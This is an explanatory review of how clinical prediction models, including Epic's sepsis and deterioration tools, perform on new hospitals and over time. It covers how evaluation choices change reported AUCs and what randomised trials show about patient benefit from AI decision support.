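Most of the evidence comes from two public US data sets: MIMIC, from a single Boston hospital, and eICU, from many hospitals. Of the 84 studies, 70 used at least one of them and 36 used no other data. The average fall in performance therefore mostly reflects how models perform when they move between a few American data sets. The 14 studies that used neither are too few for a reliable comparison.

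### Epic's prediction tools

Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to the hospitals that use its record software. Those hospitals can run the models as delivered or adapt them to local data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of these tools, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. It pools the AUCs of the five tools that had more than one study.

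| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned Readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Patient No-Show | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, did as well as Epic reported. A model that predicts death in intensive care had an AUC of 0.89 in its only study, close to the 0.90 Epic reported.

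Patient selection explains some of the gaps for the other tools. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, is from 467 patients receiving antibiotic infusions outside hospital, while three general hospitals in North Carolina had AUCs of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, close to Epic's 0.73. The end-of-life index had an AUC of 0.82 in 215,731 older adults, and 0.73 and 0.71 in two small studies of cancer patients. The pooled AUC of 0.76 gives the small studies nearly as much weight as the large one, so 0.82 is the fairer figure to compare with Epic's 0.89 for general use. Patient selection doesn't explain the sepsis model's gap, because all 11 of its results are from general inpatients and all are below Epic's range.

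Variation between sites matters at least as much as the averages. The Deterioration Index had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85 at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven group. Patel and colleagues report that at least 93% of the variation in each tool's results reflects real differences between sites rather than chance. Chance variation is tiny with tens of thousands of patients at many sites, which makes such a high percentage almost inevitable, so the range of AUCs is more informative.

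Thresholds don't carry over well either. At a score of 45, the end-of-life index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in patients with metastatic cancer, but a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% in the older adults. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its predictions.

### When the AUC hardly falls

Some reviews find almost no difference between internal and external results. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies and found an average AUC of 0.839 in internal validation and 0.830 in external validation. There are several reasons to doubt that the drop is really this small.

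The internal average covers 25 studies and the external one only 8, so if teams mostly tested their better models externally, the two averages could look alike even if every model got worse. Rockenschaub and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the change within each study. Three of the eight external tests used later patients from the same source, and a fourth used part of the same large data set. Li and colleagues took the best result whenever a study gave several for one model, and rated 23 of the 26 studies at high risk of bias.

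The averages are also imprecise. If we treat them as independent, the interval for their difference runs from a rise of about 0.06 to a fall of about 0.08, which easily includes the average fall in intensive care.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* and found only one independent external validation. The AUC in that study was 0.746 internally, but 0.590 and 0.523 in two other groups of patients. One study can't establish a typical fall, but it shows that the internal results of the other 25 may be a poor guide to performance in new patients.

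Selective publication probably makes external results look better than they are. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish a disappointing test of their own model, and that independent researchers have little incentive to run one. Companies can also keep a model's equation secret, so outsiders can't test the model. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious sign of publication bias, but they point out that the models that reach external validation may be the ones most likely to pass. Most of the apparent stability in the kidney disease review could therefore come from having few validations, and selected ones, although some models, such as the covid-19 one, do keep their performance.

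### Why performance falls

If the internal figure was too optimistic, performance would have fallen even on new patients at the original hospital. The model in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* was built on 928 patients and tested on 152 later patients with similar characteristics. The AUC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, so the predicted risks were far too extreme. Because the patients had hardly changed, overfitting is a more likely cause than drift.

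A model's AUC depends partly on case mix. It tends to fall when patients are more alike, and so harder to tell apart, and it can rise when they vary more. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models on data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised the trial figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the trial patients being more alike.

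Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest also training a model on the new hospital's data alone, to help tell whether AUC fell because the imported model transfers poorly or because the new patients are harder to rank. If the imported model has an AUC of 0.70 and the local one 0.71, the patients are hard to rank and the imported model is doing about as well as can be expected.

Performance can fall when a new hospital lacks some of a model's inputs or records them differently. Hospitals use different scanners and laboratory kits, and staff ask different questions. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. In another study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, a model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to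 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on scanner and on how urgently the scan was ordered.

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, gives an extreme case. Five models for chronic kidney disease had an AUC of 1.00 on 61 test patients from an Indian hospital, but AUCs between 0.48 and 0.58 on 97 patients from Boston. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data, and calls the exercise a stress test. The missing inputs may not fully explain the drop. The Boston diagnoses were based on creatinine, a blood measurement the models also received, so a model could have ranked these patients well on creatinine alone.

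A model trained on rough blood pressure readings from a busy ward can make worse predictions when given careful research readings. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* therefore recommends collecting validation data the same way the clinic will collect data when it uses the model.

EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a team monitoring only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

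Drift often affects the overall level of risk more than how well a model ranks patients. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 intensive-care admissions in southern Poland over nearly ten years. They repeatedly fitted a model to earlier admissions and tested it on the next group. The AUC held up, but the model predicted too many deaths in the final period. The link with death changed over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics, but only 6 of those changes remained after adjustment for hospital and case mix. A model can also cause drift itself, because its original predictions become too high if staff act on its warnings and prevent some deaths.

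### What recalibration and retraining can repair

Unlike recalibration, retraining re-estimates the weights of the predictors from new patients, so it can change the ranking.

| Cause | Recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Corrects risks that are too extreme | Improves the ranking if there are many more patients |
| Patients harder to tell apart | Can't raise the AUC | Helps little without better predictors |
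| Inputs missing or recorded differently | Corrects the average risk | Can help, but fixing the data comes first |
| Outcome more or less common than before | Usually enough | Seldom needed |
| Predictors linked differently to the outcome | Not enough | Needed |

The smallest adjustment to a model changes only its baseline risk. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model for severe coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. The aneurysms affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, and the developers corrected the baseline. If the patients were otherwise alike, moving a model from the first city to the second would require multiplying the predicted odds by about 4.4, raising a 5% risk to 19%.

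*Validation of prediction models* suggests that adjusting a model's baseline risk will often be enough. Among patients in hospital with heart failure, baseline risk varied substantially between hospitals and periods, but the effects of the predictors hardly varied. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports less encouraging results. It followed three models from 2014 to 2023 and updated each one whenever its calibration slipped. The updates restored both calibration and accuracy for the readmission model, but they kept the models for death and pneumonia calibrated without restoring their accuracy.

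*Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends choosing how to fix a model based on the type of failure and the amount of new data. Retraining on a small hospital's records brings back the overfitting that the original developers may have avoided with a larger data set. Epic recommends adapting the second version of its sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters.

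### One external test

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. They call a single external test a snapshot of performance in one place at one time.

One of their examples is a model for death in hospital from covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the AUC at a new site would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, with a range of 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred at one new hospital, and only about half as many as occurred at another. A paper that tested this model at a single new site could have correctly reported an AUC of 0.63 or 0.87.

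Some papers call a model validated if its AUC on new data is above 0.7 or 0.8, or if the confidence interval for that AUC includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for either rule. The second is easier to meet with a small test set, because the confidence interval is wider and so more likely to include the original figure.

Some journals require an external test in every paper that presents a new model. Collins and colleagues object to this, as do Van Calster and colleagues, because teams may choose a convenient data set or report only a favourable result. Collins and colleagues think careful internal validation may be enough at first if the development data are large and represent the intended patients. This argument is weaker for models that could have learned a shortcut or a leaked answer, because internal validation can't detect either problem. One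 external test might have exposed the hip fracture model's reliance on the scanner.

A single test can therefore reveal a bad model more reliably than it can confirm a good one. A paper that reports a single test should limit its claim to the hospitals, years and patients that test covered. It should also report calibration, which usually varies more between sites than the AUC does. Good results from dozens of varied sites would be much stronger evidence, but Van Calster and colleagues would still want a hospital to test the model on its own patients before using it and to keep checking it afterwards.

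## What does a high AUC mean for sepsis alerts on the ward?

ADNEX gives each woman one risk estimate before surgery, but a sepsis alert recalculates a patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes until discharge, so a long stay can produce hundreds of scores. Researchers have to decide which scores count before they can calculate an AUC, and that decision can change the AUC more than moving the model to another hospital does. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is used at hundreds of US hospitals, is a good example because researchers have evaluated both of its versions in several ways.

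### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and told customers its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, close to the pooled 0.65 for this version. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the PPV was 12%.

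Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that each hospital has to tune the model before switching it on. The low threshold could explain many of the false alarms, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

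Epic's better argument was that the model is meant to catch patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss, and that it would probably have identified 183 of them in this study. These patients had sepsis, were flagged by the model, and did not get antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

The model also failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of them got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Including those the model flagged, clinicians treated roughly 860 patients with sepsis late. The model flagged 21% of these patients, compared with 17% of patients who never had sepsis. The patients Epic intended the alerts to help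 were therefore only slightly more likely to trigger one than patients without sepsis.

Epic and the University of Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US public health and Medicare agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the dispute was about the definition and timing of sepsis. Both AUCs can be correct, but Epic's measured how well the model predicts that a clinician is about to act, which clinicians don't need an alert to tell them.

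### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood tests and antibiotics. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, so its score crosses the alert threshold at 10:20. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If researchers count every score before 11:00, they credit the model with 40 minutes of warning, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

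Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's performance came from scores like this. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, and 3,766 of the patients (4.9%) developed sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean a clinician already suspects sepsis.

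| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. The AUC of 0.62 also overstates the model's ability to give early warning, because in 85% of the sepsis cases a clinician had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than chance.

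Part of the last drop probably comes from having less information earlier in a stay, rather than from the model following doctors. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first treatment order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. On that rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians had ordered.

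A lactate order is also weak evidence that anyone has recognised sepsis, since doctors order the test for other reasons. It was the first of the four orders in 47% of the sepsis cases. But the AUC was only 0.55 when the researchers ignored tests and used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, so the model performed poorly even without counting lactate orders.

### Version 2 at four health systems

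Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses decision trees instead of a regression. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model locally. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and ignored scores after onset. To compare the sites, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

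| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. But the site with the highest AUC did not have the highest PPV. Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less and most patients were easy to tell from those with sepsis.

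The thresholds didn't carry over between sites either. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 14, the model flagged 25 of them and missed 16. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, so staff would have had about 190 flagged patients to check, 165 of whom did not have sepsis. The number of alerts could have been higher, because the median patient had 93 scores and each score of 14 or more could set off a new alert.

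The count of 41 also excludes some patients with sepsis. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded those scores and anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, or another 18 per 1,000. When they are included, the model flagged 25 of 59 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 42% instead of 60%. Doctors probably recognised many of these patients on arrival, so the exclusion is defensible, but a hospital should not expect alerts for 60% of its sepsis cases.

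Version 2 seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell further when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Clinicians' responses to the alerts can also raise the AUC. The alerts were live during the study, and Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but the bias is probably small. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals, which were already using version 1 alerts,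 switched to version 2. The Mass General Brigham test, in which clinicians couldn't see the scores, also gave a similar AUC.

### One score per stay or every score

All the AUCs in the table count each encounter once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compares that approach with one that counts scores throughout the stay. The data came from 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays, 1,049 (3.3%) of them involving sepsis, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The hospitals ran version 2 silently and without local adjustment. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

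The patient-level method produces one score per stay:

1. For a patient with sepsis, take the highest score in the eight hours before onset.
2. For a patient without sepsis, take the highest score in the whole stay.
3. Calculate the AUC from these scores.

The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and positive predictive value was 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for each true one.

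The prediction-level method follows patients through time:

1. Two hours after admission, take each patient's highest score from the past two hours.
2. Record whether sepsis begins in the next eight hours.
3. Calculate the AUC across the patients at that hour.
4. Repeat this every hour, then average the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

This gave an AUC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

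A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission. Her score is above 25 for ten hours on the first day, drops, and rises above 25 again for the five hours before onset. The patient-level method counts her as one success and ignores the earlier ten hours. With hourly checks and an eight-hour horizon, the prediction-level method counts five true alerts and ten false ones, which is closer to what her nurses would have experienced.

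Short stays also improve results under the patient-level method. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. A patient who goes home after five hours has had little time to set off a false alarm. The method requires knowing when sepsis began to pick the right eight hours, and nobody on the ward knows that in advance.

Length of stay can also lower the AUC. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested an intensive-care model on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis or the end of the record, patients without sepsis usually had more hours of scores, and so more chances of a high one. Cutting off their scores at times matched to the patients with sepsis raised the AUC by 0.08. The same problem may have lowered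 version 1's AUC at Michigan, which was 0.47. Half of the patients with sepsis there met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours.

### Why the gap is smaller elsewhere

Wong and colleagues also scored every prediction, with a smaller loss of AUC than at Tufts.

| Site | AUC, one result per encounter | AUC, every prediction | Horizon | Alerts per true alert |
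|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 12 hours | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.81 | 12 hours | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.84 | 12 hours | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.85 | 12 hours | 21 |
| Tufts | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours | 25 |

At Mass General Brigham the fall was also small, from 0.89 to 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Tufts was the only one of these sites to use the model without adjusting it to local patients, but that probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.24, because its patient-level AUC of 0.86 was about as high as the other sites'.

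The averaging method is a more likely reason. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. Scores were also highest early on, with 13.6% reaching the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If researchers pool the scores from all hours, the AUC rises when a model gives higher scores to new arrivals, who are the most likely to develop sepsis soon. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. The other studies probably pooled their scores, which would have raised their AUCs. Clinicians already know how long a patient has been in hospital, so the Tufts figure may be closer to what the model adds, though it comes from a single hospital group.

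The last column varies much less than the AUCs do. Staff at every site would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis, because sepsis is rare in any window of a few hours. At MetroHealth, with a four-hour horizon, the AUC was 0.86, the sensitivity 37% and the specificity 96%. Those figures, together with the 43 alerts for each true one, imply that sepsis followed within four hours of only about one prediction in 400. At that prevalence, even a 4% false-positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

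The prediction-level method also has problems. With an eight-hour horizon, an alert nine hours before onset counts as false, although a doctor might have found it useful. Patients with long stays contribute more scores, so they influence the average more. A patient whose score stays above 25 for ten hours counts as ten alerts, although the nurse may have had to deal with only one.

### What a paper on repeated predictions should state

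A paper first has to state its unit of analysis (patients, alerts or individual scores), because the choice can greatly change the results. If version 1 at Michigan alerted only once per patient, staff would have to check 8 patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan, or 15, according to Healthcare Innovation. If they checked patients again every time the score rose above 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would be 109.

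The time horizon should match what staff are supposed to do in response to an alert. For version 2 at Michigan, at the same threshold of 14, there were 69 alerts per true one with a four-hour horizon, 35 with a 12-hour horizon and 8 when the horizon was the rest of the stay. The figure of 8 is relevant if an alert puts a patient on a watch list, as Wong and colleagues suggest. If it calls a nurse to the bedside, 69 is more realistic. The AUC fell from 0.75 at four hours to 0.72 for the rest of the stay, so reporting only the AUC would make the longer horizon look worse.

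Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and papers need to state how long the muting lasts and how they scored the muted hours. In the Berlin data, at a threshold with 80% sensitivity, patients without sepsis each set off an average of 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Muting for four hours reduced that to about three a day. Muting does not make an individual alert more likely to be right, and the PPV at the four US health systems stayed low with eight hours of muting.

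At Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the prediction-level AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. That is a danger, but the scoring may exaggerate it. If an alert fires correctly seven hours before onset, muting covers every hour until sepsis begins. Scoring those hours as having no alert would count them against the model, even though the nurse had already been warned.

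Lead time needs the most careful definition. Researchers usually calculate it only for patients whom the model flagged, so a model that misses 40% of cases can still have a median lead time of several hours. The calculation can also include alerts that had little to do with the later illness. In Oregon, a quarter of the successful alerts came more than 81 hours before onset, and it is hard to believe that an alert three days early predicted that sepsis. Lead time also depends on which later event it is measured to. At Emory, the median alert came 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria, but 1.4 hours before a clinician's first order.

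A more informative figure is the share of all patients with sepsis whom the model flagged early enough to change their treatment. At Tufts, the model had a patient-level AUC of 0.86 and flagged 650 of 1,049 sepsis cases, with a median warning of two hours. So about 325 patients, or 31% of those with sepsis, had an alert at least two hours before onset.

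## Do patients fare better when a high-scoring model is used?

Even a timely sepsis alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it. The action must also work and be something staff would not have done anyway. A test set can't measure whether any of these conditions are met.

### From score to outcome

Suppose 100 hospital patients develop a dangerous infection. An alert with 80% sensitivity would flag 80 of them but help only about four, if we assume invented but plausible shares of patients who get through each step between the alert and a benefit.

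| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient in time | 80% | 80 |
| A nurse or doctor sees the alert | 90% | 72 |
| They believe it and start treatment | 60% | 43 |
| They would not have started as early without it | 50% | 22 |
| Earlier treatment prevents a serious complication | 20% | 4 |

Raising the sensitivity to 90% would help about half a patient more, while getting staff to act on 90% of the alerts they see, instead of 60%, would help about two more. The table also leaves out the harm to uninfected patients whom staff treat because of a false alarm.

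The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of flagged patients on wards where it was visible. Staff on those wards gave new antibiotics to 81% of flagged patients, compared with 72% on wards where the alert ran hidden from staff.

### Between the test set and routine use

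A hospital can check these steps in stages. In silent running, the model scores current patients but nobody sees the results, as at Tufts and Mass General Brigham. This shows how many alerts staff would get, how many would be right and whether the live data feed works, but not how staff would respond. In the next stage, early live evaluation, a few clinicians use the model on real patients under close supervision. This can reveal alerts that come at the wrong time or that nobody understands, but it involves too few patients to measure the effect on outcomes.

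Finding out whether patients fare better when a model is used takes a randomised trial. Researchers often randomise whole wards or practices, because a doctor who gets alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently too. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for the SCREEN trial, describes running the alert silently on all 45 wards for two months, then making it visible on five more wards every two months, in random order.

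Few models are tested in patient care. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases up to May 2026 for studies that compared AI decision support in live use with ordinary care, and found nine, six of them randomised.

### What reviews of the trials found

Most randomised trials of AI in medicine report a benefit. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) covers 86 trials up to 2023, of which 70 (81%) had a positive main result. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review with different inclusion criteria. Of its 54 trials, 40 (74%) were rated positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative.

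Of those 54 trials, 22 tested chatbots and other adaptive tools, which had the most consistent benefits, and 17 tested systems that detect patterns in images or signals. The other 15 tested models that predict risk or recommend decisions. Results in these 15 were less consistent and depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. Twelve of the 54 trials compared the AI with no intervention or a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to show than a comparison with good ordinary care.

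The outcomes used to measure benefit also vary between trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 trials, of which 22 (71%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Most of these outcomes were steps in care rather than measures of patients' health. The main result of one trial was that operators captured a particular ultrasound view of the heart 28 seconds faster. Ong and colleagues rated only seven trials as having a low risk of bias. They found fewer major cardiac events with image-based decision support (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96), but the certainty of the evidence for all their pooled outcomes was low or very low.

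Results in intensive care look similar. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials, five of which tested AI. The tools improved at least one step in care in eight trials and reduced deaths in two.

The strongest evidence on deaths in Taj and colleagues' review comes from a Taiwanese trial with 15,965 patients. Doctors in one group received an AI reading of each patient's heart tracing, with a warning if the patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of their patients died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Taj and colleagues caution that the benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk tracings, but this is the pattern to expect if the warnings caused it. Another Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients, used AI readings to find weak hearts. Doctors who received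 the readings diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% in the control group, but deaths within 30 days did not change.

### A success in breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, as Lund University describes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. Earlier analyses found that the software-supported method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

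Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

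| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did, but they did not show that it was lower. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the paper presents these counts only descriptively, so the evidence is weaker than ICT Health's headline suggests.

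Going by the published figures, radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, while the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have caused symptoms later, and some might never have done so. The effect on deaths from breast cancer is therefore uncertain, but cutting reading work by 44% without missing more cancers is a gain where radiologists are scarce. It also helped that the software fitted into a job radiologists were already doing, so nobody had to remember to use it.

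### An accurate stethoscope that changed little

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* tested a device that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity and checks for signs of heart failure, irregular rhythm and valve disease (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope detected a weakly pumping heart with an AUC of 0.85 in 2,960 US adults.

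The researchers randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was, if anything, slightly lower in the practices with the stethoscopes (ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02).

Doctors and nurses decided for themselves when to use the AI stethoscope. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, covering at most 1.8% of the practices' registered patients. Kelshiker explains in Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps and did not connect well with their record systems.

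The same article highlights that patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who weren't. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors probably used the device on patients who were already breathless or had palpitations, who would have had more diagnoses anyway. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, adds that the device has to beat a doctor with an ordinary stethoscope, who can often detect an irregular rhythm from the pulse.

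In a Nigerian trial of 1,195 women, an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding pregnancy-related heart weakness compared with ordinary care. Heart ultrasound is scarce there, so ordinary care was easier to improve on.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Studies of sepsis alerts have found faster treatment more reliably than fewer deaths. The first four rows come from Taj and colleagues and the last from Critical Care Reviews.

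| Alert | Comparison | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model with a message to a pharmacist, US | Random assignment of patients | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 |
| Machine-learning alert, Thailand | Random assignment by shift | 574 | Antibiotics within an hour for 68%, against 60% |
| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | Before and after | 6,217 | Deaths 1.9 percentage points lower |
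| TREWS, five US hospitals | Alerts confirmed within three hours against the rest | 6,877 | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower |
| SCREEN, five Saudi hospitals | Wards switched on in random order | 60,055 | Deaths 15% lower after adjustment, no difference before |

The Thai model had an AUC of 0.93, but patients got antibiotics a median of only four minutes sooner. Staff in the comparison group already had a simpler alert and were treating 89% of patients within three hours.

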